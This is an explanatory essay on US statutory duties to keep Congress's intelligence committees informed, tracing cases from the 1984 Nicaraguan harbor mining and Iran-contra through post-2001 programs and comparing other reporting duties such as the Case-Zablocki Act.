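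Section 3091 also requires the President to ensure that the committees are told "promptly" of any illegal intelligence activity and what he is doing to correct it. The 1980 committee read "illegal" broadly, to include breaches of executive orders and presidential directives and significant violations of agency rules. In 1991 Congress removed the qualifications on this duty, so officials cannot use a sensitive source as a reason not to report a crime. But someone must first decide that the activity was illegal. The Senate committee accepted that the President might investigate first and report only when his officials had confirmed a probable violation. If an agency's lawyers sincerely believe that an activity is lawful, this clause does not require anyone to report it.

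The intelligence committees must promptly alert their chamber, or another committee, to any intelligence matter that requires its attention. The Joint Committee's critics might have welcomed such a duty. A senator in Symington's position today could at least argue that the intelligence committee should bring the facts he lacked to his own committee.

### What counts as significant

Section 3092 requires the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the agencies to keep the committees fully and currently informed of all intelligence activities except covert action. The duty specifically includes significant activities that the agencies anticipate and significant intelligence failures.

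The statute does not define "significant". The Senate committee that reported the 1976 resolution considered an activity significant if it had policy implications, because it was very costly or could affect relations with other countries. Day-to-day work under existing policies did not count. In 1980 the Senate Intelligence Committee expected to tell the executive branch which categories of activity it wanted to hear about in advance, and to discuss those categories with officials. In 1991 the committee described significant activities more briefly as important new program initiatives and specific activities with major foreign policy implications.

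These tests suit an operation that could embarrass the country abroad better than a laboratory discovery, which might cost nothing and have no immediate effect on any foreign government. The agencies' examples are more varied. Those that the Congressional Research Service lists from the intelligence directive *Congressional Notification* include activities that could foreseeably lead to deaths, a widespread failure of a collection system, and new collection techniques that differ significantly from earlier ones.

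A "significant failure" could be a major error in analysis or prediction, the breakdown of a technical collection system or a secret operation, or a failure to protect sources. The 1980 committee also wanted to know what the agency was doing to prevent a repetition. The statute sets no deadline for reporting a failure. In 2001 Congress required reports of failures and anticipated activities to be in writing, with the pertinent facts and an explanation of why the matter is significant, so an oral report is no longer enough.

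"Anticipated" is clearer, because it means notice must come before the activity. The 1980 committee expected to hear of an operation when the President approved it. William Colby, a former Director of Central Intelligence, described a case in which this might be impossible, where a cable arrives in the middle of the night offering an opportunity "of vast importance" and the reply must go out within three hours. Many activities that are not covert actions never reach the President for approval, so they have no equivalent point at which an agency must stop and notify Congress.

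Agencies must also give a committee what it requests for its authorized work, and since 2010 this has included the legal basis for an activity. The 1980 committee did not expect the agencies to deliver their "entire product" to its offices each day, and it usually did not want the names of spies.

### "Due regard" for secrets

The agencies owe the duties in section 3092 only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting certain secrets from unauthorized disclosure. Most disputes over what an agency may keep from the committees concern these words. The section on covert action uses the same words to limit its general duty to keep the committees informed.

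The 1980 version applied the qualification to all classified information, which covered almost everything the committees would want to hear. In 1991 Congress narrowed it to classified information about "sensitive intelligence sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters". The Senate committee's examples of exceptionally sensitive matters were the operational details of military deployments and extraordinarily sensitive diplomatic contacts.

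According to the 1980 report, the need for secrecy might in "extremely rare circumstances" lead officials to withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of an operation. The committee gave the example of an American ally with a spy in the cabinet of an imaginary country, Ruritania. The ally will share the spy's reports only if nobody but the President and the Director of Central Intelligence learns who he is. The committees would not ask for his name. But if Ruritania had invented the reports and the United States suffered harm by relying on them, the committees would have "every right" to learn his name.

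In this example, officials withhold one name and the committees can know everything else. Cumming read the committee's explanation the same way. He argued that Congress had accepted that officials could withhold sensitive aspects of a program, but had not explicitly recognized a right to hide the program's existence. He also noted that the executive branch might reply that even a general discussion of some programs could expose how they work. If officials accept that reply, the exception could cover a whole program, and the more closely guarded the program, the more easily they could use the exception. The words "extremely rare" do not help the committees much here, because they are in the committee's report and not in the statute.

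Section 3091(e) also treats the intelligence committees as authorized recipients. Officials cannot cite the Act as authority to withhold information from them on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure.

This seems to contradict the "due regard" clause, but the Senate committee wrote in 1991 that it intended both to have effect. The likeliest way to reconcile them is that an official may not withhold a fact on the ground that the committee is not cleared to know it, but may argue that the fact is so sensitive that each extra person who knows it creates an unacceptable risk of a leak. Lawyers can tell these arguments apart, but a committee that receives nothing may not know which one the agency relied on.

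Congress placed some limits on the exception. The 1980 committee insisted that it gave officials no statutory right to defy a congressional subpoena. The 1980 Act also made the whole duty subject to the constitutional authorities of the two branches, which some people took as an admission that the President could disregard the duty. Congress deleted those words in 1991. A President can still claim executive privilege, but must base the claim on the Constitution rather than the Act.

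### Covert action and the meaning of "timely"

For covert action, the U.S. Code instead requires the President to approve each action in a document called a finding, which states that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write a finding first, his staff must record the decision at once and write the finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened or authorize a violation of the Constitution or a statute. It must name the agencies taking a significant part and state whether outsiders, such as another country, will take part.

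The President must report a covert action finding in writing to the intelligence committees as soon as possible after he approves it and before the action begins. In 1991 the Senate intelligence committee warned that waiting until the last moment would defeat the purpose of this requirement, because the committees' advice has to take the place of the public debate that normally precedes a major foreign policy decision.

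The President must also report "any significant change" in a covert action and "any significant undertaking" within it. Since 2010 the statute has listed six factors he must consider when deciding whether an undertaking is significant. They include risk to life, large expenditure, the need for wider authority (including for research and development) and serious damage to diplomatic relations if the secret came out. He has to consider these factors, but none of them automatically requires a report.

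Under the Gang of Eight option, the President may report a finding to the congressional leaders alone if he judges this essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The statute defines none of these terms, and Cumming concluded that the President alone appears to make this decision. In the *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference*, which accompanied the 1991 Act, the House and Senate negotiators wrote that they intended the option for cases of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life". They expected the President to restrict knowledge within the executive branch to the same degree. They also limited the option to covert action, whereas the 1980 Act had allowed it for any significant anticipated activity.

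In 2009 the House committee tried to let the intelligence committees write the rules for restricted notice. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress adopted the Senate's milder changes in 2010. The President must now tell every member of the committees when he has reported something to the leaders only, and give a general description of it. Members who know that a finding exists can then press for access to it. If he still wants to restrict access after 180 days, he sends his reasons only to the leaders who already know.

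If the President gives Congress no prior notice, he must later "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he did not notify them earlier. Congress took the phrase "in a timely fashion" from Hughes-Ryan. In December 1986, Charles Cooper, a Justice Department lawyer, concluded that the phrase gave the President "virtually unfettered discretion" to choose when to give notice. Both intelligence committees rejected this opinion. When they asked President George H. W. Bush to reject it too, he replied that he expected to give notice "within a few days" and would rely on his constitutional powers if he waited longer.

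Congress kept the phrase "in a timely fashion" in the 1991 Act rather than requiring notice "within a few days". The negotiators recorded their view that the phrase meant what Bush had promised. They admitted that their interpretation could not bind him if the Constitution allowed him to wait longer, and that only the courts could settle whether it did. In practice, the limit on delay therefore depends partly on trust. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to run the CIA, said he would contemplate resigning if the President withheld notice for more than a few days.

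There is also some doubt about who must receive late notice. The Congressional Research Service argued in 2013 that a President who gives no advance notice must afterwards inform the full committees. The statute's wording supports this, but the Senate committee wrote in 1991 that he could notify only the Gang of Eight "after initiation" as well.

Congress kept part of Hughes-Ryan's financial sanction, so no agency may spend money on a covert action until the President has issued a finding. He can meet that condition without telling anyone in Congress. But the CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a contingency reserve, which it may draw on only after its director has notified the appropriate committees.

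### Does "including" widen the duty or narrow it?

Each general duty in these sections lists particular matters after the word "including". An official could read those matters as examples of what a duty to report everything covers, or as a guide to what Congress really wants to hear.

The statute's text favors the broader reading because Congress wrote "all intelligence activities" and then named some of them. If the named matters were the whole duty, "all" would add nothing. The 1980 report addresses the point almost directly, saying that if the committee had not designated a collection activity as significant, the agencies would "of course" still have to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of that activity.

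The named matters also extend the duty a little. A planned operation is not obviously an "activity" yet, and a failure to predict a war may not be one either. By naming both, Congress removed an excuse for not reporting them. It also attached extra requirements to the events it named.

| What the committees must hear about | By when | In what form | Can officials invoke "due regard"? |
|---|---|---|---|
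| Intelligence activities in general | "Currently" | Not specified | Yes |
| A significant anticipated activity | Before it begins | In writing, with facts and an explanation | Yes |
| A significant failure | Not specified | In writing, with facts and an explanation | Yes |
| An illegal activity | "Promptly" | Not specified | No |
| A new covert action, or a significant change to one | Before it begins, or "in a timely fashion" afterwards | In writing | No, but the President may limit notice to the leaders |

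An official working from these rules will naturally focus on the events that require a document. An old NSA explanation for staff describes a congressional notification as a letter about a "significant intelligence activity" or a "significant intelligence failure", and then quotes the general duty as the reason for writing one. The CIA's *Reviewing and Reporting Significant DI Activities to Agency Management and Congress*, a notice to its Directorate of Intelligence, also begins with the general duty. But it tells managers to review activities "on the threshold" of the notification requirements, which implies that some activities fall below it.

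The agencies' common rules narrowed the duty in the same way. An earlier version of the intelligence directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 112*, repeated the duty to inform the committees of all intelligence activities. It then required written notice of four categories: significant anticipated activities, significant failures, significant activities and illegal activities. In effect, an agency had to report something lawful in writing only if it was significant. The House Intelligence Committee quoted both the general duty and the four categories in a report on the 2017 budget, so it knew the agencies had divided the duty this way.

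These documents do not show that the committees missed anything as a result, and agencies also inform them through briefings, budget requests and answers to questions. But a busy official has a form and a definition for each named event, and only the word "fully" as a guide to everything else. That makes it easy to adopt the narrower reading without deciding to, even though it is probably wrong in law.

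The statute therefore combines a standing duty to inform with specific events that trigger a report. It relies mainly on the triggers for covert action and mainly on the standing duty for other intelligence work. Congress has not changed the words "fully and currently informed" since 1980. Its main additions since 1991 have been to the specific rules around them. In 2022 it added another early trigger, which bars an agency from establishing a "controlled access program", an intelligence program with special restrictions on who may know of it, until the agency has notified the intelligence and appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers. On paper, the general duty already covered such a program.

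## What was kept from the intelligence committees under that duty?

In late May 1984 Senator Barry Goldwater, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent the Director of Central Intelligence a copy of the 1980 Act in which he had underlined the duty to keep the committees fully and currently informed. The committee had just learned how little it knew about the mining of harbors in Nicaragua. The mining dispute and the Iran arms sales arose under the 1980 wording, and three later cases arose under the 1991 law.

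### Mines in Nicaraguan harbors

The committees already knew a good deal about the CIA's work in Nicaragua. From late 1981 the agency supported the contras, rebel groups fighting the leftist Sandinista government, and it briefed both committees on the findings that authorized this support. In 1983 the Senate committee decided that the program had grown beyond what members had understood it to be, and refused to approve more money until President Reagan signed a new finding. William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, brought an outline of it in August. Members thought it too broad, and the version that Reagan signed in September largely met their concerns, according to the Senate committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1984). L. Britt Snider writes in *The Agency and the Hill*, a history that the CIA published in 2008, that the administration agreed that CIA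 personnel would not take part in paramilitary activities themselves.

Early in 1984 the administration doubted that Congress would keep funding the contras and directed the CIA to step up the campaign. The new attacks included mining harbors to keep ships away. On April 6 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the CIA was behind the mining. The mines had reportedly damaged eight ships from five nations, according to The Washington Post. On April 10 the Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12. Goldwater, normally a firm supporter of the administration, wrote to Casey that this was "no way to run a railroad".

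Casey replied that he had mentioned the mining twice in committee hearings and had briefed one member separately. The committee's staff director, Robert Simmons, gave a different account. He said members had heard in 1983 that the contras were training to lay mines, and assumed that any mining was the contras' own work. A dispute over money dominated a March 8 briefing, because the administration had asked another committee for $21 million without going to the intelligence committee first. Casey won the committee's support for the money on March 13 without giving more detail about the mines. Simmons said the first sign that people other than Nicaraguans were involved came on March 30.

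The clause at issue required the agencies to tell the committees in advance of any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The Senate committee found that Casey had failed to notify it adequately, although one member, Jake Garn of Utah, disagreed. Both sides may have described the hearings accurately. Casey could mention "mining" in a long session about money and believe that he had complied, without making clear to the senators that the United States was doing it. By the definition used earlier, the duty did not catch the event, because the committee did not learn of it in terms it could understand.

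Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's vice chairman, resigned his post on a Sunday television program and returned only after Casey formally apologized and conceded that his notice had been inadequate. In its 1984 report, the committee conceded that some people might have thought it "could have been more vigilant", but said that an oversight committee must rely heavily on the agencies to volunteer what it needs to know.

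### The list that Casey signed

On June 6, 1984, Casey signed an agreement with Goldwater and Moynihan, which became known as the Casey Accords, on how he would report covert action. Snider describes two main promises. Each finding would come with a "scope paper" setting out the precise activities it covered and assessing the risks and gains of each. Casey would also tell the committee of new activities under an existing finding if they were politically sensitive or had gone to the President for approval.

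The second promise supplied a trigger that the 1980 Act lacked. The committee had known of the Nicaragua finding, but the Act did not specify when a new step within a reported operation needed its own notice. Anyone with the papers can check whether the President has approved an activity, but deciding whether it is politically sensitive takes the kind of judgment that Casey had already made badly.

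The agreement called for a joint review after a year, which Durenberger (1985), in *Letter to William J. Casey from Dave Durenberger*, mentions as under way that November. Senator Dave Durenberger had succeeded Goldwater as chairman. A draft of the review, dated October 25, 1985, survives in a folder in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Intelligence Oversight* papers. It would have required notice before any of these events in an ongoing paramilitary operation, even when no senior official had to approve the change:

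- The CIA supplied significant military equipment for the first time, or significantly changed its quantity or quality.
- A planned transfer of equipment would substantially change the operation's objective, scope or risk.
- The CIA supplied lethal material for the first time, or significantly changed the quantity or quality of weapons.
- The CIA supplied equipment that others could identify as American.
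- The involvement of US military or civilian staff, contractors or agents changed significantly.

The last item covers who was doing the mining, which the committee had misunderstood. Other paragraphs called for notice when an operation received substantial unusual support from another agency or a foreign government, or when it might raise serious questions under a treaty. The committee had at first relied on a duty to report everything, but after one bad surprise it listed the particular facts it wanted to be told.

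The draft still left room to withhold information. The word "significant" limited most items on its list, and its final paragraph made every promise subject to the exceptional circumstances in which the 1980 Act allowed restricted or delayed notice. Casey had sought more latitude in the spring of 1985, when he proposed that the President could withhold notice until he chose to give it. Both committees refused. Casey and the Senate committee reached an agreement on June 17, 1986. He promised "every reasonable effort" to report findings and significant developments as soon as practicable, and to report significant transfers of military equipment. The House committee rejected these terms.

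The same year, Congress passed a law requiring intelligence agencies to notify the committees when they were considering transferring military equipment or services worth $1 million or more outside the government, unless the transfer took place openly under the arms export laws. A dollar figure leaves officials little to interpret, unlike the word "significant", but it gives them a reason to split a large shipment into small ones.

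### Iran: an order not to tell

When Casey reached an agreement with the Senate committee in June 1986, the President had already ordered him in writing not to tell it about a covert program that sold missiles to Iran.

The program had begun the previous August, when Reagan approved an Israeli request to sell American-made antitank missiles to Iran, and Iran's allies in Lebanon released one of their American hostages. In November Oliver North, the National Security Council staff member who ran the initiative, got the CIA's help in flying antiaircraft missiles to Tehran. The agency's deputy director, John McMahon, learned of the flight afterwards and insisted on a presidential finding. Reagan signed one on December 5 that approved the shipment retroactively. It also directed that the committees not be notified, because he feared they would object and that a leak would endanger the remaining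 hostages. A second finding, on January 17, 1986, authorized the CIA to support further sales and again directed that the committees not be notified.

Part of the system worked, because the rule that a covert action needs a finding was specific enough for McMahon to insist on it, even after the fact. The duty to inform the committees led to no similar objection that changed the outcome, because the President had ordered in the finding itself that they not be told.

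A Lebanese magazine disclosed the sales on November 3, 1986. Reagan briefed the leaders of Congress on November 12, and Casey appeared before both committees on November 21. Casey acknowledged that the CIA had supported the sales but denied that the agency had known what was being shipped. The Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy* put the delay at about ten months, which would be consistent with counting from the January finding. Counted from Reagan's approval of the first sale, the delay was fifteen months.

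The same staff was hiding a second operation. From the summer of 1984 it had raised money for the contras from foreign governments and private donors while Congress prohibited American support, and it later added profits from the Iranian sales. The committees could see that the contras were well armed, and in 1985 and 1986 they repeatedly asked whether the United States was behind it. Officials denied it to members who were receiving more briefings on Nicaragua than ever, because the committees had demanded updates every two weeks on the CIA's contra operations.

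Some of the CIA officers who briefed the committees knew about North's network. Congressional investigators found that these officers tried to learn as little as possible about it so that they would have less to conceal. One of them said he was in a "giant nutcracker" between the White House and Congress. A court later found that some officers had given false or misleading answers to direct questions. A duty to volunteer information depends on what officials know, so it gives officials caught between the two a reason to avoid learning more.

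Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* quotes the conclusion of the majority on the congressional investigating committees that the affair came from "the failure of individuals to observe the law", not from the law itself. That explanation is persuasive for the contra operation, which Congress had forbidden and about which officials gave false answers, but less so for the arms sales to Iran, because the administration had a legal argument for its silence.

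### How long is "timely"?

That argument depended on the words "in a timely fashion", which the 1980 Act used to limit delay when the President had given no prior notice. Charles Cooper set it out on December 17, 1986, six weeks after the sales became public, in the Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986).

Cooper began by arguing that the Constitution makes the President the country's representative abroad, with wide powers of his own, and that secret negotiations and intelligence operations are central to those powers. He relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 Supreme Court decision that described the President as the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He concluded that a statute affecting these powers must leave the President as much discretion as its words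 allow.

Cooper then argued from the wording. "Timely" is vague, and Congress had accepted that a President might sometimes give no notice before an operation. That permission would mean little if the President had to give notice during the operation. So he read "in a timely fashion", the phrase in the clause for unreported covert action, to mean as soon as the President judges that telling the committees will not interfere with success. By contrast, he read the general duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" as strict about time. The Senate committee had interpreted that phrase in 1980 as requiring notice "forthwith, without delay".

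Cooper took two further steps that made the President's discretion almost unlimited. He thought several related operations might count as a single undertaking, so the President would not have to report the first until the last was over. He also thought the President could delay the notice the CIA must give before drawing on its contingency reserve. That notice otherwise gives Congress an independent warning that a new operation is starting.

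During the 1980 debate, Representative Edward Boland, then chairman of the House committee, told a colleague that the President "must always give at least timely notice". The bill's sponsor, Senator Walter Huddleston, wanted the committees told as soon as possible, though he admitted that the executive branch disagreed. Stansfield Turner, Casey's predecessor, testified that Congress should generally be told about long-running activities at the start. Cooper answered that Turner had said only "generally" and had not addressed long operations that endangered lives. Lloyd Cutler, who had been President Carter's counsel, thought the law gave a President a little leeway "but certainly not 12 or 18 months", according to the press article *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*.

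Cooper acknowledged room for dispute and said that time pressure had kept him from setting out all the arguments on both sides. His statement of the facts also omitted the contras. But the main weakness of his reading is that it could have let the President delay notice indefinitely, because the sales had no natural end. A second hostage came home in July 1986, others remained captive, and the staff began looking for new Iranian contacts in September. As long as someone in the White House hoped for another release, the President could say that disclosure might endanger success. The committees learned of the program because a magazine printed the story, and it is hard to identify any earlier date on which Cooper's rule would have required Reagan to tell them.

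In 1989 William Barr, who then held Cooper's post at the Justice Department, drafted a letter that read the opinion more narrowly. It said the President could withhold notice only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, and only until those circumstances ended. Rostow (1989) summarized the draft for the National Security Adviser in *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action*. Even on Barr's reading, the arms sales could have stayed secret while any hostage remained in danger.

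Some senators wanted to require notice within 48 hours. The leaders of the Senate committee gave up that limit in a 1989 agreement with the White House. According to the Los Angeles Times, the agreement allowed longer delays in some situations and no notice at all if the President invoked his constitutional powers. A 48-hour deadline would have ended the argument over what "timely" meant, but no statute could settle whether the Constitution allowed the President to withhold notice.

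### Telling only the leaders after 2001

In the weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international communications of people it linked to al-Qaeda, including calls and messages with one end in the United States. He described the program publicly on December 17, 2005, after press reports had exposed it. He said officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. Some of those leaders said that only the Gang of Eight had been briefed.

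The law allowed the executive branch to notify only eight members of Congress, rather than the full committees, if the program was a covert action. Cumming concluded that it looked like intelligence collection. If so, the general duty applied, and leaving out the full committees appeared inconsistent with the law. The executive branch's best defence was the "due regard" clause for sensitive sources and methods, which Cumming recognized as a possible exception. It is disputed whether that clause can justify telling eight people when the statute names two committees.

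The leaders also disagreed about the purpose of the briefings. Bush said the leaders had been able to express approval or disapproval. Senator Jay Rockefeller and Representative Nancy Pelosi said they had raised concerns but had no opportunity to approve or reject anything. Others who attended could not remember anyone objecting.

The CIA's program of secret detention and harsh interrogation was a covert action, so notice could in principle be restricted. The agency began telling the leaders of the intelligence committees about the interrogation methods in the autumn of 2002, after it had started to use them. It did not brief the rest of the Senate committee until September 6, 2006, the day Bush announced the program to the public. The committee later accused the CIA of impeding its oversight and giving it inaccurate information, in a study whose summary it released in December 2014. In its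 2013 reply to the study, the CIA conceded that some of its statements had been wrong but denied that it had set out to mislead.

The fourth CIA case concerned a program, begun after the 2001 attacks, to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders. Leon Panetta, who became Director in February 2009, learned of it that June. He ended it and told both committees the next day. Officials who defended the long silence said that the program had never become fully operational. However, the duty covers "significant anticipated" activities, and a plan to send teams to kill people abroad is significant before anyone travels. The defence is stronger if senior officials never really expected to use the program, because then they could argue that they did not anticipate any activity.

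The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Clause in dispute | What officials told Congress, and whom | How the full committees learned the rest | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor mining, 1984 | Prior notice of significant anticipated activities | Brief mentions in two Senate hearings and a separate briefing for one member | Press reports and follow-up questions | Weeks to a few months |
| Arms sales to Iran, 1985–86 | Notice "in a timely fashion" | Nothing, to anyone in Congress | A Lebanese magazine | About 15 months from the first sale, ten from the second finding |
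| NSA surveillance, 2001–05 | The general duty and "due regard" | More than a dozen briefings, reportedly for the Gang of Eight only | Press reports | About four years |
| CIA detention and interrogation, 2002–06 | Covert action and its restricted notice | Briefings for the committees' leaders | A briefing on the day the President went public | About four years |
| CIA program against al-Qaeda leaders, 2001–09 | Prior notice of significant anticipated activities | Nothing to the committees | A new Director told them | Nearly eight years |

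The last case is the only one in which the program's own agency told the committees before the matter became public, and it did so only under a Director who had arrived after the withholding began.

### A partial briefing in 2026

A recent dispute is harder to classify as a case of withholding from the committees. On October 29, 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, had passed intelligence to China and had been in a relationship with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Justice Department said in November that it had not concluded she was a spy. On November 24 officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave staff of both intelligence committees a classified briefing, according to Deutscher (2026), *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress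 about Alice Huang*, which relays accounts in the *Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

The officials summarized what the agencies had collected. They reportedly left out the most sensitive information and a classified memo drafted under the supervision of the Secretary of State, and the staff asked for a copy of the memo. The briefing came almost four weeks after the first article, but the notice was not necessarily late, because the committees' leaders may have heard about the matter earlier in a letter or a restricted briefing.

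It is also unclear what the standing duty required here. Information about one person's ties to China is a product of intelligence work rather than an intelligence activity, so an agency could argue that it need only provide it on request. A committee could reply that signs of a foreign intelligence link to the head of a company central to AI are too important to wait for a request. The obligation is clearer for the memo, because the staff asked for it and the agencies must answer the committees' requests.

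### What reached the committees

The failures are famous partly because they were exceptions to a steady flow of reports. The Senate committee held 99 meetings, hearings and briefings on the record in 1979 and 1980, 133 in 1981 and 1982, and 127, more than one a week, in 1983 and 1984, the period of the harbor mining. Some of these sessions were about bills and budgets, so the tally doesn't show how many activities the agencies reported.

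The CIA's largest covert operation of the 1980s, arming the Afghan resistance to the Soviet Union, shows the ordinary pattern better. President Carter signed a finding for it in January 1980, and both committees supported the program. Casey consulted them in 1984 before he told the Saudi government that the United States would raise its contribution to $250 million the following year. When senators worried that weapons were disappearing on the way, a member of their staff traveled to Pakistan that summer to follow the supply line, despite strenuous objections from CIA officers. For most of 1985, the committees discussed whether to supply Stinger antiaircraft missiles.

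Even there, Casey told only the leaders and staff directors of the two committees about the Stingers, two days after Reagan approved them in March 1986. Neither committee held hearings in response. Their leaders apparently agreed with the decision, and the episode is not generally remembered as a scandal. If the missiles had been as unpopular as the harbor mines, members might well have asked why they had learned of the decision after the President made it.

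Notice also let members oppose an operation while it could still be changed. In November 1985 the White House told only the Gang of Eight about a new finding on aid to rebels in Angola, but when Reagan approved weapons for them in March 1986, officials briefed the full committees. The House committee's chairman, Lee Hamilton, objected that the United States was escalating a war in secret and proposed to stop the aid until Congress had debated it in public. The House rejected his amendment by 229 votes to 186, but he was able to force the vote because officials had told him of the finding in time.

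After the Iran disclosures, the Senate committee's chairman, David Boren, announced in the fall of 1987 that it would review every covert action program each quarter rather than wait for reports. A regular review sets a date when someone must account for each known operation, but it cannot include an operation that nobody has reported.

### Why the known failures do not give a failure rate

Nobody outside the agencies knows how many events they should have reported or how many they left out, so a handful of known failures among hundreds of briefings doesn't show that the duty nearly always works.

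Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agencies sent the committees 200 proper notices over some period and that four omissions later came to light. If those were the only omissions, the agencies failed to report about 2 percent of what they should have. If outsiders discover only one omission in ten, there were 40, and the rate is about 17 percent. The committees would have received the same 200 notices in both cases, so they could not tell from their files which was true. No public source supplies the real numbers.

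The known omissions are also an unusual sample. Mines damaged foreign ships, and Iranian officials knew who had sold them missiles, so people outside the American government had information and a motive to reveal it. An omission that only a few officials know about, and that harms nobody able to complain, is much less likely to become public. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often omissions are discovered.

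A committee can count refusals more easily than omissions, because it knows what it asked for. In the fall of 1979 Carter signed a finding to help moderate groups in Nicaragua, and the CIA briefed both committees on it. When they asked for further briefings on the agency's activities, they were told that a "presidential embargo" prevented them. Boland wrote a furious letter to Turner, who persuaded the White House to lift the embargo. Boland could object because he knew the finding existed, but committee members could not object to the Iranian finding of January 1986, which they did not know about.

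## What have duties to report listed events caught and missed?

Researchers have estimated how much has gone unreported under one listed-event duty, but nobody can say how much the intelligence agencies have left out under their standing duty. Signing an agreement or sending in troops often leaves evidence outside the report to Congress. The four US duties below differ considerably in how much outsiders can check.

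| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Zablocki Act (1972, amended 2022) | An international agreement other than a treaty and, since 2023, some nonbinding deals | Originally 60 days after the agreement took effect, now monthly | Secretary of State to Congress |
| War Powers Resolution (1973) | Sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities, sending them into a foreign country equipped for combat, or substantially enlarging a combat-equipped force there | 48 hours | President to Congress |
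| Notice of sensitive military cyber operations (2017) | A risky cyber operation outside acknowledged fighting | 48 hours after the operation | Secretary of Defense to the defense committees |
| "Urgent concern" procedure for intelligence whistleblowers | A complaint that an inspector general finds credible | Seven days after the inspector general forwards it | Director of National Intelligence to the intelligence committees |

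### Counting the agreements that Congress never received

Presidents can bind the United States to an international agreement without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Since the late 1930s, these "executive agreements" have made up well over 90 percent of the country's international agreements. In 1969 the Senate set up a subcommittee under Stuart Symington, which discovered military aid and base agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. Three years later, the Case-Zablocki Act required reports of one kind of event, an international agreement taking effect. The Secretary of State then had 60 days to send Congress the text.

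Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, tested how well this reporting had worked. They requested the cover memos that the State Department sends to Congress with each agreement, and obtained 5,689 of them after a lawsuit. The memos covered unclassified agreements reported between January 1989 and January 2017, and the department told a federal court that the set was complete. They then compared the memos with other collections of agreements, mainly HeinOnline, a commercial legal library that had gathered many texts from the National Archives. HeinOnline held 2,027 agreements with no matching memo.

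The Act did not cover all of these 2,027 agreements. In a random sample of 92, 20 percent were treaties that the Senate had approved, 9 percent were not legally binding and 2 percent only carried out an earlier agreement. Another 20 percent or so might have been too minor to count, although the researchers had little confidence in that judgment because the government publishes no clear test. Excluding all four categories would leave about 1,000 agreements, or about 1,400 if the arguably minor ones were kept. Hathaway and colleagues concluded that the department should have reported "well over a thousand" agreements that it apparently did not. Since it did report 5,689, this suggests that Congress missed between 15 and 20 percent of what the law entitled it to see.

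The estimate may be too high, because the State Department keeps poor records. A government lawyer told the researchers that the department had misfiled its 2014 security agreement with Afghanistan, which kept nearly 10,000 American troops in the country. Papers on several Afghan aid agreements turned up when the department moved offices. Congress may therefore have received some of the seemingly missing agreements. However, the government's own public series contained 610 agreements without a memo, and a significant number took effect on signature or soon after, so they were not treaties.

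The estimate may also be too low. HeinOnline held the text of 83 percent of the agreements that the department reported, and probably a smaller share of the unreported ones, because for years the department had sent HeinOnline whatever it sent to Congress. The study did not cover classified agreements.

Some of the gap came from agencies that did not tell the State Department what they had signed. The Act made the Secretary of State responsible for reporting agreements, but the Secretary often neither negotiated them nor knew they existed. Among agreements on finance, trade and investment, 45 percent had no memo, compared with 17 percent of defense agreements. Lawyers for the US Trade Representative believed their own approval process let them bypass the State Department's, but the State Department's lawyers disagreed.

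When reports did arrive, they were often late. The State Department's database marked about 40 percent of the agreements from 2006 to 2013 as late, and the department attributed 290 of the 643 delays to its own offices and 142 to the Defense Department. Congress had been trying to fix this for decades. In 1978 it began to require a yearly explanation of late reports. For two years in the 1980s and three in the 2000s, it barred agencies from spending money on agreements reported late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. An outside audit seems to have helped at least once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, criticized the system in 1976, and its *Reporting of U.S. International Agreements by Executive Agencies Has Improved* (1978) credited the State Department with clearer rules and better controls.

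Even with perfect compliance, Congress would have learned of an agreement only after the country was bound by it, so the original Act caught very little by the definition used earlier.

### The 2022 amendment and its first audit

In 2022 Congress rewrote the Act, effective September 2023. The State Department must now report monthly, and it must report each agreement twice, once after officials sign or finalize it and again when it takes effect. Congress may therefore see an agreement in time to oppose it.

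The amendment also extended the reporting duty to nonbinding deals that could significantly affect US foreign policy. These deals contain political promises but create no legal obligations, and the original Act did not cover them. Lawfare, a website on national security law, says the most prominent deal to avoid the Act in this way was probably the Obama administration's nuclear deal with Iran. Under the new rules, the State Department has published its legal authority for a nonbinding memorandum with Iran signed on June 17, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

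The chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can also make a nonbinding deal reportable by writing to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee used this power to ask for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The Secretary sent the diplomatic notes with the next month's report. The senator could make this request because the Secretary had already announced the arrangements publicly.

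GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) is the first audit of the new system. The State Department reported 311 agreements and nonbinding deals between October 2023 and March 2025, and 90 of them were late at one or both stages, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. That share is lower than the 40 percent of 2006 to 2013, but the deadlines are different, so the lower share alone does not show that reporting has improved. GAO also found that the State Department did not track which agencies were sending their texts late. The auditors measured whether Congress received reports on time, and a deal that nobody sent to the State Department would not be among the 311.

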